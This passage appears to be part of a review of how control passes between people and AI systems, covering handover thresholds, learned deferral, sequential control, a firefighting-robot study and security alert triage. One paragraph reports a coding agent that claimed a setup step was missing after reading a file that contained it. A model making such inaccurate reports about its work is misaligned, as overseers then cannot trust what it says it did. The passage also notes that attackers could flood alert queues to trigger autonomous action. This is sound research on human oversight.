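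The gap should therefore widen as the penalty for a handover grows. Yan and colleagues derive such a gap from a model in which every handover subtracts 0.20 points from the team's score. Let $V_H$ be the best score the team can expect from now on if the human is in control, and $V_A$ the best score if the AI is. With full information, switching from the AI to the human is worthwhile only when $V_H - V_A > 0.20$, and switching back only when $V_A - V_H > 0.20$. When the two values differ by less than 0.20, the current party keeps control.

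Some systems use two thresholds for other purposes. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, measure how far a person's habitual choices differ from an AI's, on a scale from zero to one:

$$D = S\!\left(\tfrac{P_H + P_A}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}S(P_H) - \tfrac{1}{2}S(P_A)$$

$P_H$ and $P_A$ are the frequencies with which the person and the AI have chosen each available action, and $S$ is Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of frequencies is. If the person picks one of two actions 90% of the time and the AI picks it half the time, $D$, the measure of their disagreement, is about 0.15. The thresholds divide the scale into agreement, disagreement, and a middle zone where a further rule settles who acts. In the version the paper develops, the person keeps final authority and, in the middle zone, steps in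 with probability $D$. Unlike hysteresis, this rule ignores who acted last, so control can still switch back and forth from one decision to the next. The paper's contribution is theoretical. Agreement is also a doubtful reason to trust either party, because people and AI systems can make the same mistake.

Thresholds can also govern the override. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a person should take over from a robot only if their inclination to intervene, $p$, is high enough to justify the cost of switching. If $h$ is the cost to the human of taking over and $a$ is the cost of an autonomous handoff, the simplest version of the paper's condition can hold only when

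$$p \ge \frac{h}{h + a}$$

With equal costs, the minimum is 0.5. If taking over costs the human three times as much, the minimum rises to 0.75. The paper suggests alerting people whose inclination stays below a lower limit, and treating inclinations that stay above an upper limit as a possible sign of too little trust in the robot.

### Learned deferral

Learned deferral trains a model to recognise which cases the AI should pass to a human, whereas a threshold on workload treats all cases alike at a given moment. Yan and colleagues credit Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 with formulating it. These researchers applied it to predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes, detecting hate speech, and reading chest X-ray reports, among other tasks. A security team could use the same method to choose which alerts an analyst sees.

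Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system defers case $x$ and 0 if the AI decides it. Using the earlier notation for the two losses, and writing $c$ for the cost of asking a person, training looks for the rule that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - r(x))\,L_A(x) + r(x)\,(L_H(x) + c)\big]$$

For each case the system pays either the first term or the second, so the best rule defers when

$$\mathbb{E}[L_H \mid x] + c < \mathbb{E}[L_A \mid x]$$

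The penalty for asking a person can cover their time, the delay, and the work they would otherwise have done. In its main experiments, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets this penalty at a tenth of an error per consultation. Adding it raises the expected total for the person who errs on 5% of decisions to 15%, so the AI that errs on 12% should keep a typical case.

Deferring to a person helps when the AI's errors cluster in recognisable cases. Suppose the AI errs on 24% of hard cases, which make up 40% of the total, and on 4% of the rest, for an average of 12%. If the person errs on 5% of both kinds and each deferral carries a penalty of 10 percentage points, the system should defer the hard cases and keep the easy ones, because $5 + 10$ is less than 24 but more than 4. The overall error rate falls to $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.4\%$.

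To learn who should decide each case, the system needs records of past cases that show what was known at the time, the right answer, and what the person decided without the AI's help. Organisations often have the first two but not the third. The records must also include people's decisions on cases that the AI now handles. Once the system is running, people see mostly the hard cases, so it stops collecting evidence about how well they would do on the others.

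The method fails when human accuracy depends on something missing from $x$. In the example, training data from both quiet and busy periods give only the person's average error rate on hard cases, 13%. Adding the 10-point penalty for asking gives 23, still below the AI's 24, so the system learns to defer hard cases at all times. During overload, the person errs on 25% of these cases. This brings the overall error rate during overload to 12.4%, slightly worse than if the AI had decided everything, and the deferred cases add to the person's workload when they are already overloaded. Training only on records from quiet periods would produce the same rule with more confidence.

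Adding workload to $x$ fixes part of the problem, but every deferral also adds to the person's workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person may receive in a set period:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{batch } b} r_{ij} \le H_{b,j}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is 1 if person $j$ gets case $i$, and $H_{b,j}$ is the most that person $j$ can handle in batch $b$, such as one day's work. The length of the period matters because a limit of 400 cases a month would allow 100 in one day, which a limit of 20 a day would prevent. A cap also does not account for people performing worse as they approach it.

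*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents FALCON, a system that assumes a person's accuracy first improves with practice and then falls with fatigue. FALCON tracks how much work the person has done, and may leave a moderately hard case with the AI so that the person is still fresh for a harder one. The paper tests FALCON in a simulation based on psychological principles, so the system's usefulness at work depends on how well the assumed changes in accuracy match those of real people.

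The system can also keep learning from outcomes as it works. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* tests this with experts who are not always available and whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random guessing. The system can adapt to a change in accuracy only as fast as it receives the right answers. If a tired doctor misreads an X-ray, the mistake may come to light months later, too late for the system to adjust to the doctor's tiredness.

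All these methods assume that the AI may make the final decision. Where only a person may, a system can still vary its advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes a system that switches between two AI models. One is trained to match people's judgments where they are confident, which builds trust, and the other to be accurate where they are unsure. In the paper's evaluations, team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with an ordinary AI trained for its own accuracy. The allocation is still static, since the human always decides.

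### Sequential control

A rule based only on the current decision can switch control when it would be better to wait. Suppose each handover does as much harm as half an error, and giving an overloaded person's work to the AI prevents 0.13 errors per decision. Over a rush of five decisions, the switch prevents 0.65 errors, which outweighs the harm of one handover. However, returning the work afterwards does another 0.5 errors' worth of harm, and leaving it with the AI adds 0.07 errors for every quiet decision. The person should therefore keep control unless the rush will last at least eight decisions, when the 1.04 errors prevented outweigh the harm of both handovers.

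In sequential control, a system chooses who makes each decision by considering how that choice affects everything that follows, including later handovers. Yan and colleagues apply this method to a project that either a human or an AI can control. A human in control chooses what to do and how carefully to check the AI's contributions, whereas an AI in control works alone with a minimal automatic safeguard. The human is more reliable but costs more.

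Their central assumption is that AI errors come in clusters. They call the resulting risk "turbulent" and distinguish two kinds of incident. In a state incident, the AI misrepresents the project or its surroundings. In an action incident, it attempts or reports something that its tools or the situation don't allow. They found both in the log of a real coding agent. The agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown where the script was. Later it read a file that contained a setup step and then claimed that the step was missing.

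A Hawkes process, a standard model of events that make further events more likely, describes the clustering. In their simulation, the rate of incidents of type $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + (1 - e_t)\sum_{j}\sum_{t_k^{j} < t} A_{ij}\,\big(1 + 2(t - t_k^{j})\big)^{-3/2}$$

The baseline $\mu_i$ is the rate with no recent incidents. Each past incident of type $j$, at time $t_k^{j}$, adds an amount to the rate that starts at $A_{ij}$ and fades. $A_{ij}$ is 0.4 when $i$ and $j$ are the same type and 0.1 when they differ. Checking effort $e_t$, between zero and one, reduces the amount that past incidents add but does not change the baseline.

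The baseline rate of state incidents is 0.35 per unit of time. Immediately after an incident, with the AI working alone, the rate roughly doubles to 0.75. One time unit later it has fallen to 0.43. If a human took over at once and checked with an effort of 0.9, the rate would be only 0.39. Without checking, each incident would eventually lead directly to an average of half an additional incident. These additional incidents would lead to others, so each spontaneous incident would result in about two incidents in total, including itself.

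There is some evidence that incidents also cluster outside the simulation. Yan and colleagues fitted models with and without a memory of past incidents to logs from coding agents, and compared them on 78 sessions that contained 52 incidents. The model with memory predicted the timing of incidents better by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which is about 21% more probability per incident. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the incidents are provisional.

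The controller seeks the highest expected value of a single score:

$$g(X_T) + \int_0^T \big(f(X_s) - C_s - 0.15\,\nu_s^2\big)\,ds - 25\,[X]_T - 0.20\,J_T$$

$X$ is the quality of the project. $g$ rewards its final value, and $f$ rewards its progress along the way. $C$ is the operating cost, which is higher under human control. $[X]_T$ measures how much quality has fluctuated, and $J_T$ counts handovers. The controller sets a rate $\nu$, and the handover happens after a random wait that averages $1/\nu$. The term $0.15\,\nu^2$ penalizes urgent switching. Yan and colleagues warn that this mechanism is no substitute for an emergency stop, because the wait is random.

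The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and gradually favours those that score well. It received 40 running tallies of past incidents, which faded at different speeds, but had no access to the true incident rates. It was then tested on 4,096 simulated runs that began under AI control and 4,096 that began under human control.

| Policy | Score when the AI starts | Score when the human starts |
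|---|---|---|
| Approximate best with full information | −93.262 | −94.230 |
| Learned switching, with incident memory | −93.608 | −94.676 |
| Learned switching, without the fading tallies | −94.954 | −97.219 |
| Always AI | −98.127 | |
| Always human | | −96.027 |

Learned switching with incident memory scored 4.519 points higher than always using the AI and 1.351 points higher than always using the human. Points are units of the model's own score and don't correspond to errors, hours or money. Each handover deducts 0.20 points, so the gains equal the deductions for about 23 and 7 handovers, respectively. The fixed deduction for operation is 1.75 points per unit of time larger for the human than for the AI, and runs last eight units.

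The smaller gain is more informative, because a designer limited to a fixed allocation would have chosen the human. The result also depends heavily on the weight of 25 that the researchers put on instability. Even if incidents stayed at their baseline rates, the fluctuations linked to them would incur a penalty of about 53 points per run, more than half the total score. A smaller weight would change the gains and perhaps the ranking.

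Switching was also hard to learn. Yan and colleagues trained eight versions using four learning algorithms, each with and without the fading tallies. In runs that began under human control, seven of the eight scored below the fixed human policy. The confidence intervals cover chance variation between simulated runs but not between training attempts, so they don't show how often a new attempt would succeed.

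The successful controller switched about once or twice per run. Doubling the penalty for each handover made it mostly stay with whoever had started. The human was then in control for 43% of the time in runs that the AI began and 82.5% in runs that the human began, compared with 46% and 58% under the original penalty. A wider gap between thresholds has the same effect, but here the controller learned the behavior from the switching penalty. The controller also gave the human more time when incidents triggered each other more strongly, and less when the penalty for human work was higher.

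### Learning within rules that people set

A learned controller may score best by giving the AI decisions that an organisation wants a person to make. HAAS prevents this by applying governance rules before any learning. A rule may assign a task outright, such as by requiring a human for regulatory reviews, or limit the AI's autonomy. The system then learns which of the arrangements the rules allow works best.

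It has five to choose from. The human works alone, leads with AI help, or works in parallel with the AI, or else the AI leads with human validation or works alone. The learner is a contextual bandit, a program that tries options, observes the result of the one it tried, and takes the features of each task into account. A simple bandit scores option $k$ as

$$Q_k + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}$$

$Q_k$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_k$ is how often the program has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of trials. The second term favours options the program has rarely tried, and $C$ sets how strongly. The version in the main experiments predicts the reward from the task's repetitiveness, technical depth, creativity, ambiguity and need for human contact. The reward combines quality, speed, cost and the worker's well-being, which includes fatigue and loss of skill. Unlike sequential control,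 the bandit learns from the immediate reward and doesn't plan for later decisions.

HAAS can also respond to fatigue by giving the AI more of the work while the human stays in charge, so authority doesn't switch back and forth. When the human leads with AI help, the AI's share of a moderately complex task rises from 20% at a fatigue level of 0.5 to 38% at 0.8.

Pelechano and colleagues simulated software and manufacturing work under five levels of governance. The light and moderate levels limit the AI's autonomy on risky tasks. The strong level also requires human validation for some work, such as code review and quality inspection, and the very strong level reserves a few tasks for humans. The table gives the average simulated cost in euros over eight work cycles.

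| Governance | Software, cost per feature | Manufacturing, cost per batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161.48 | 147.13 |
| Light | 162.47 | 144.62 |
| Moderate | 184.86 | 151.31 |
| Strong | 199.05 | 139.07 |
| Very strong | 243.77 | 144.65 |

In software, each tightening of the rules raised the cost. In manufacturing, strong governance had the lowest cost and also reduced the worker's fatigue. Across eight scenarios, four in each field, no governance was best in four and strong governance in the other four. Strong governance was best for complex software projects and no governance was best for launching a new manufactured product, so the best setting didn't depend only on the field.

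The ranking also depended on how long the scenarios ran. When the researchers doubled the length of the two standard scenarios to 16 cycles, moderate governance became cheaper than no governance in both. They suggest that the learner needed more time to find good arrangements among those the rules allowed. An organisation that ran a short trial might therefore reject rules that would have lowered its costs later.

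In all eight scenarios, always using the AI cost less than any arrangement that involved people, largely because of the simulation's assumptions. In software, a human costs €50 an hour and the AI €2, and in the standard scenario the AI alone also produces far better work than the human alone. The governance rules therefore determine how much an organisation will pay to keep people involved.

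## What happened when decisions in simulated rescue were allocated by situation?

Pelechano and colleagues simulated the worker as well as the AI, so their results depend on how they assumed people would behave. In Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment, 72 people worked with a simulated robot. Each person completed one task with the robot's sensitivity threshold set to 3.5 and another with it set to 5.0. The robot gave people 70.62% of the decisions at the lower threshold and 18.58% at the higher one.

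People had more moral trust in the low-threshold robot, agreed more with its allocations, and scored higher on meaningful human control when they worked with it. The experiment detected no difference in how many victims they rescued. Both robots allocated decisions dynamically, so the experiment doesn't show whether dynamic allocation beats static allocation.

### The task

Participants saw a two-dimensional grid with 14 offices, a safe zone, fires, and victims with mild or critical injuries. The robot found its own way to the nearest unexplored office, put out fires and cleared fallen iron. The participant supervised it through buttons and a message window. The building would collapse after 150 game minutes of six seconds each, so a task took at most 15 minutes.

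Four kinds of decision came up:

- Every 20 game minutes, four times in all, someone had to choose between continuing to search for victims and switching to fighting the fire.
- When the robot found mildly injured victims in a burning office, someone had to choose whether to put out the fire or evacuate them first. Extinguishing first sometimes gave iron time to fall and block the exit, and evacuating first sometimes let the fire spread.
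- Once per task, after 30 minutes, someone had to decide whether to send in firefighters to locate the source of the fire.
- When the robot found a critically injured victim, someone had to decide whether to send in firefighters for a rescue.

The simulated firefighters always turned back if conditions were too dangerous, so a reckless order could fail but could not kill them.

### How ratings became a rule

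Expert firefighters first named the four features they considered most important for each kind of decision. Verhagen and colleagues then described situations with different values for these features, and 54 people rated how morally sensitive each situation was, from zero to six. The raters also explained what would have to change in a situation for them to rate it much higher or lower. This produced 1,153 data points, and the researchers fitted a separate linear formula for each kind of decision. They dropped the duration of the fire because it did not significantly predict the ratings.

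The formulas reflect fewer people's opinions than the number of data points suggests, because each rater supplied about 21 points on average. The weight given to time in the rescue formula is also less certain than it appears, because the building had 30 minutes until collapse in both versions of the survey's rescue scenario. The estimated effect of having more or less time therefore seems to come from what raters imagined when asked what would change their rating.

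With a high temperature and a distant victim, the rescue formula reduces to 6.47 minus 0.050 for each minute left before collapse:

| Minutes before collapse | Predicted sensitivity | Robot with threshold 3.5 | Robot with threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.47 − 4.00 = 2.47 | Robot decides | Robot decides |
| 50 | 6.47 − 2.50 = 3.97 | Human decides | Robot decides |
| 20 | 6.47 − 1.00 = 5.47 | Human decides | Human decides |

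The top row illustrates the formula but could not occur in the game, because the temperature did not pass the safety threshold until 50 minutes were left. With 80 minutes left, the low temperature reduced the sensitivity by another 1.91, to 0.56, so either robot would make the decision itself. Between 51 and 50 minutes left, the rise in temperature increased the sensitivity from 2.01 to 3.97. From then on, the low-threshold robot handed over the decision about a distant victim, while the high-threshold robot kept it until 29 minutes were left, about two minutes later in actual play.

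A decision could also go back to the robot. If the team had put out more than 80% of the fires with 25 minutes left, the temperature dropped again. For a distant victim, the sensitivity then fell within a minute from 5.17 to 3.31, below both thresholds, so either robot would now make a decision it would have handed over a minute earlier. By 21 minutes, the sensitivity had risen to 3.51, and the low-threshold robot would hand the decision over again.

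The other formulas respond to different features. This table applies them to some situations:

| Decision | Situation | Sensitivity | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep searching or fight the fire | Several people inside, fire source not found, 110 minutes left | 5.63 | Human | Human |
| Keep searching or fight the fire | Same, but number of people unknown | 4.72 | Human | Robot |
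| Extinguish or evacuate first | One victim, fast-spreading smoke, fire source not found | 4.24 | Human | Robot |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | Same, but fire source found | 2.51 | Robot | Robot |
| Send firefighters to find the source | Several people inside, 120 minutes left, temperature close to the safety threshold | 4.44 | Human | Robot |

Going from 150 minutes to none changes the sensitivity of the choice between searching and fighting the fire by only 0.3, whereas whether anyone is inside changes it by about four points. The team knew the number of victims beforehand in only one of the two tasks. By the formula, both robots would always hand over this choice when the team knew that people were inside. When the number was unknown, the low-threshold robot would always hand it over and the high-threshold robot would always keep it. So the same party made this choice throughout a task,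 even though the rule could respond to the situation. The allocation could change during a task mainly for rescues and for the choice between extinguishing and evacuating.

The formulas summarise people's ratings and do not follow from a moral principle. For example, a victim close to the fire makes a rescue decision slightly less sensitive. In the formula for locating the fire source, one known victim adds 3.76 points and several add only 3.26. A designer who wants a robot to act on such ratings must decide whether to reproduce or correct these patterns.

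To choose the thresholds, Verhagen and colleagues asked the raters to score, from −3 to +3, how comfortable they would be with the robot making each decision. A line fitted to the scores fell below zero at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers treated this as the appropriate point for a handover and set one robot's threshold below it and the other's above it.

### Measuring meaningful human control

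People who get more decisions don't necessarily have meaningful control, just as a driver who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car may not. Philosophers have proposed two conditions for such control. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible for it. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does.

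In a 2024 focus group, Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts how to measure these ideas when people and firefighting robots share decisions. The experts favoured measuring tracing quantitatively, with situation awareness and performance as objective indicators. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The experts also thought that good outcomes could help verify control, but that judging how much control people had requires knowing the reasons for those outcomes. The researchers therefore proposed combining interviews with responses collected during and after a simulation. Agreement among five experts doesn't show that these measures work.

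The 2024 paper also classifies what people do when a robot keeps a decision for itself. If the robot has wrongly classed a morally sensitive decision as minor, taking it over is a *hit* and leaving it with the robot is a *miss*. If the decision is minor, taking it over is a *false alarm*. Misses are the most serious, because the robot then makes a decision that a person should have made. The paper lists overload and underload as possible causes of misses.

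The 2025 experiment turned these proposals into a score with five components, each scaled from zero to one:

| Component | How the experiment measured it |
|---|---|
| Exercising control | Seven survey statements on matters such as time pressure and discomfort |
| Involvement | Quiz questions about the situation, such as how many victims the team had rescued |
| Understanding the robot | Quiz questions about the robot, such as when it decides for itself |
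| Interaction with the robot | Share of allocations that the person handled as the researchers' standard required |
| Understanding of responsibility | Two survey questions about how responsible the person and the robot were for bad outcomes |

The researchers paused each task twice for the quizzes. They then combined the components in stages, taking the lower value each time, so the final score is simply the lowest of the five:

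$$C = \min(a, b, c, d, e)$$

Suppose someone scores 0.6 for exercising control, 0.75 for involvement, 0.5 for understanding the robot, 0.9 for interaction and 0.7 for responsibility. Their overall score is 0.5. If their interaction score fell to 0.6, the overall score would stay the same. If their understanding rose to 0.8, the overall score would rise to 0.6.

Using the lowest component score as the overall score reflects the view that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Someone who feels responsible but doesn't know what the robot is doing doesn't have meaningful control. But this method makes the overall score depend heavily on how well the weakest component is measured. Understanding the robot was the lowest component most often, in 39.46% of cases. Some questions for this component asked which victim the robot had found in a particular office. A person could forget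 this and still understand how the robot allocates decisions.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) instead measure three kinds of control. *Subjective* control is how far people feel in control, *normative* control is how far they can make the team follow official guidelines, and *moral* control is how far they can make it act on their own values. They tested these measures in a simulated pandemic, where participants played physicians deciding which patients got scarce hospital beds. An AI either gave advice, handled patients that the participant assigned to it, or triaged all the patients after receiving instructions.

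Participants felt more engaged, could exercise more control and followed ethical guidelines more closely when the AI advised them or triaged only the patients they assigned to it. They reported a lower moral load when the AI triaged every patient. Van den Bosch and colleagues treat following guidelines as weak evidence of control, because a system can do so by coincidence.

They also point out that people can exercise some control in advance by defining when a system may act. In the firefighting experiment, the researchers did this by choosing the thresholds. The five-part score measures only the participant's control during the task, so it can't show whether choosing a good threshold beforehand makes up for less control later.

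### What the lower threshold changed

Participants rated their trust in each robot from zero to seven, using words such as "capable" and "reliable" for capacity trust and "ethical" and "sincere" for moral trust.

| Average | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 | Statistically detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (0–7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | No |
| Moral trust (0–7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | Yes |
| Meaningful human control | 50.58% | 46.90% | Yes |

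People considered the robots about equally competent, which makes sense because the robots moved, searched and fought fires in the same way. The clearest effect was on agreement, measured as the share of the robot's allocations that people left unchanged. Agreement was higher with the low-threshold robot, and people also said they agreed with that robot more.

The difference in human control is less than four percentage points, and part of it may come from how the researchers scored interaction. People were supposed to step in whenever the high-threshold robot kept a decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. The low-threshold robot already handed over these decisions, so a completely passive person would get a perfect interaction score with it but lose points with the high-threshold robot. This scoring favours the low-threshold robot, but the result is still informative, because sparing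 people the need to step in is an advantage of a low threshold.

Involving people more also had a disadvantage. Exercising control was the lowest component in 26.03% of cases with the low-threshold robot, compared with 12.16% with the high-threshold robot. This component includes time pressure and difficulty keeping an overview, so the extra decisions probably made the work harder. Interaction was the lowest component in only 1.37% of cases with the low-threshold robot, compared with 18.92% with the high-threshold robot. Lowering the threshold reduced the need to catch the robot's decisions but gave people more decisions to make under pressure. Verhagen and colleagues expect training to ease that pressure, but they did not test this.

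The rescue results provide little evidence about which threshold leads to better decisions. The researchers deliberately made the task achievable, and participants rescued between 82% and 100% of the victims, with most rescuing all of them. When nearly everyone does this well, even a real difference in decision quality may not affect the number of rescues. In a harder task, the extra decisions might have overloaded people, or human judgment might have saved victims whom the robot would have lost.

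Only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78%) noticed the difference between the robots, although the low-threshold robot gave people nearly four times as large a share of the decisions as the high-threshold robot. Of those 38, 22 preferred the low-threshold robot, 11 preferred the high-threshold robot and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to a more autonomous robot. The findings on trust and agreement support this, but only 22 of the 72 participants stated this preference. If nearly half the people working with a robot don't notice how many decisions it keeps, an organisation can't rely on them to report that its threshold is too high.

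### The interventions people didn't make

The high-threshold robot kept decisions up to a sensitivity of 5.0, but under the researchers' standard, a person should make those at 4.2 or above. Between 4.2 and 5.0, participants took the decision from the robot in only 26.99% of cases on average. The remaining cases, about 73%, were misses in the 2024 paper's terms.

For a distant victim at high temperature, the range is 45 to 30 minutes before collapse. A participant had about a minute and a half of play to notice that the robot was keeping rescue decisions that the standard assigned to people. The robot displayed the predicted sensitivity and who would decide, so participants had the information they needed to notice this.

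The standard deviation was 29.70 percentage points, larger than the average, so people differed widely. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that participants struggled to act on the responsibility they had assumed. But in interviews with 22 of the participants, those who hadn't intervened mostly said that they trusted the robot and found it competent, predictable and ethical. Some of the misses may therefore have been deliberate choices to let the robot decide.

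The experiment can't separate failures to notice from deliberate choices, because its standard comes from ratings of comfort. A sensitivity of 4.2 is where the average rater would start to feel uncomfortable with the robot deciding, not where robots start to decide badly. A participant who was comfortable at 4.8 had no personal reason to intervene. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is subjective, but they think changing it would hardly affect their results. That is plausible for trust and agreement, which don't depend on the standard, but the standard determines which decisions count toward the 26.99% figure.

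Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using human overrides as a safeguard. A designer might set the threshold at 5.0 and expect supervisors to take over any decision above 4.2 that makes them uneasy. If supervisors behave like these participants, the robot will make nearly three-quarters of those decisions. A designer who wants people to make them should set the threshold at 4.2.

### The effect of describing consequences

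Participants who heard the robot describe the possible good and bad consequences of each option changed more of its allocations than those who saw how each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score or those who got no additional information. The difference came mainly from people taking decisions for themselves.

With the high-threshold robot, people who saw descriptions of consequences intervened more often as sensitivity rose beyond 4.1, while the rate in the other two groups stayed roughly flat. This fits the researchers' view that such descriptions make people more aware of their moral responsibility. The differences were modest for minor decisions, where one would expect a similar increase if the descriptions had simply made people nervous about the robot.

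A breakdown of features shows how much the temperature or the time left raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity from an average. It may be less useful because it shows a supervisor why the robot predicted 4.5, but not what might happen to the victim if the robot decides wrongly. One participant who received no additional information said they didn't understand how the robot calculated sensitivity and judged each situation for themselves.

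The type of explanation had a small effect on people's behaviour. Across all allocations, the association between the two was 0.086 on a scale from zero to one. The test also treated allocations as independent, although its results imply that there were about 1,900, or 26 per participant. The separate test of agreement, which gave each person one score per robot, found an effect in the same direction, which makes it less likely that a few very active participants produced the result.

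Verhagen and colleagues recommend describing consequences, but more intervention isn't necessarily better. In their 2024 paper, they required explanations to raise moral awareness without biasing the operator's decisions. They wrote the descriptions of consequences in the experiment by hand, and a vivid description of harm could push a person to intervene even where the robot would decide well. They found no effect of explanations on trust or on the overall control score. Too few rescues failed to show whether the additional interventions improved decisions.

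The descriptions of consequences may also require more effort from people. Exercising control was the lowest component in 24.00% of cases in the group that saw them, compared with about 16.5% in the other groups. A robot could reduce this effort by describing consequences only for decisions close to or above the threshold, where the descriptions had the most effect on behaviour.

### Two points on a longer scale

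The thresholds of 3.5 and 5.0 are two points on a scale from robots deciding everything to people deciding everything. In the experiment, 3.5 did better than 5.0 on several measures, but a threshold of 2.5 or 4.2 might do better than either. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that people would also dislike making almost every decision themselves.

A static comparison would need a second robot that always assigned each kind of decision to the same party. It could, for example, leave every rescue decision to the human and always decide on its own whether to extinguish or evacuate. If people trusted this robot as much as the first and worked under no more pressure, measuring the situation would have added nothing. Aerial-search experiments from 1988 and a 2021 study of moral decisions in teams come closer to this comparison.

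There is also no comparison with people allocating the decisions themselves. Verhagen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred to let a machine allocate the work, but they note that this preference might change when the decisions are moral.

### A physical robot

The doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports the same experiment and figures, and adds a study with a physical robot. Controlling a robot remotely through a camera is difficult in smoke and adds to the operator's workload. Verhagen therefore built a system called TEAMS, in which the robot suggests three places to go and drives to the one the operator picks. The operator also marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map. Firefighters who advised on the design preferred explicit human control to a fully autonomous robot.

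Four people without firefighting experience tried both TEAMS and remote control in a mock building made of moving boxes, with a blurred camera image to imitate smoke. They had up to 15 minutes with each.

| Median result | Remote control | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

The four participants appreciated TEAMS because steering by joystick was frustrating, yet they found fewer than half as many victims with TEAMS as with remote control. Another 26 people watched screen recordings of both systems. They rated TEAMS as more demanding and less usable, and preferred remote control. Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor way to evaluate such teamwork because viewers don't experience how hard the steering is. That plausibly explains the difference in opinions, but not why the participants searched less of the building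 with TEAMS. Four participants are too few to settle whether more practice or faster software would close the gap.

TEAMS gives the robot more autonomy than remote control does, but its allocation is static, because the robot always proposes destinations and the operator always chooses. An expert who had steered real firefighting robots remotely watched the videos and liked the suggested destinations. But he thought the three suggestions would sometimes be inadequate and wanted the operator to be able to take full manual control when necessary, which would make the allocation adaptable.

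## What does alert triage show about allocating by situation?

In the firefighting experiment, each participant dealt with about 26 allocations. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and responds to attacks, can receive thousands of alerts a day, and analysts never open many of them. Leaving a decision to a person can therefore mean that nobody makes it, a possibility the earlier calculations left out.

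### From alert to decision

Alerts come from software that watches networks, computers and user accounts for signs of attack. A central system collects the alerts, and analysts triage them by closing each one as harmless, investigating it or escalating it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 87 core studies, describes three tiers of analysts. The first tier does the initial triage, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden attackers and examines the traces they leave. Software can filter out likely false alarms before anyone sees them, rank the remaining alerts, link those that belong to the same attack, or help analysts interpret them.

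*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, or about 3,000. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports that 40–45% of alerts are false alarms and research that found nearly 99% are.

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. At that SOC, a classifier that recognised 99% of real attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless alerts would still flag about 100 harmless alerts for every real one.

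Analysts who face such a stream develop alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities, any of which may exceed what a particular SOC can tolerate: the share of harmless alerts that analysts treat as malicious, the share on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift,

$$\Delta Q(t) = Q(0) - Q(t)$$

where $Q(t)$ is accuracy after $t$ hours of work. This fall is what makes the human's error rate depend on the situation. The evidence for it in SOCs is weaker than one would like, because the survey cites analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports for it and no measured error rates.

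Tired analysts also change the allocation themselves. Some write rules that suppress a whole type of alert, and others look only at alerts that a tool has rated severe. A suppression rule leaves the decision on every future alert of that type to software, including the few that are important.

### When the same alert needs a different decider

In a hypothetical case, an alert shows that an employee's account has logged in from another country. On a quiet morning, an analyst phones the employee, learns that she is travelling, and closes the alert within five minutes. The analyst has information the AI lacks, so the analyst should decide.

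If 600 alerts are ahead of this one in the queue, a single analyst spending five minutes on each would need 50 hours to reach it. An AI that can suspend the account at once might do better than the analyst even if it is wrong more often, because an attacker could do a lot of damage in two days. A heavy workload can therefore make the analyst the worse choice by delaying the decision, as well as by causing mistakes.

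The phase of an attack matters too. If the team already knows that someone has stolen passwords, the foreign login is much more likely to be malicious. It is then more valuable to suspend the account quickly, but doing so could also warn the attacker or lock out a colleague who is dealing with the incident. The person coordinating the response is better placed to weigh the benefit against these risks than an AI that sees only one alert.

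New kinds of attack are a separate reason to involve a person, because an AI may close an alert with high confidence even if it has never seen the technique behind it.

A long queue is a reason to give decisions to the AI and an unfamiliar threat is a reason to give them to a person, but a new attack can bring both. US Army officials seem inclined to favour speed in that case. According to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, Brandon Pugh, principal cyber advisor to the Army Secretary, suggested that human oversight may remain the default in peacetime, while a wave of attacks in wartime may call for a different threshold for letting software act. An attacker who knew that threshold could try to flood the queue to reach it.

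### Autonomy by phase of the response

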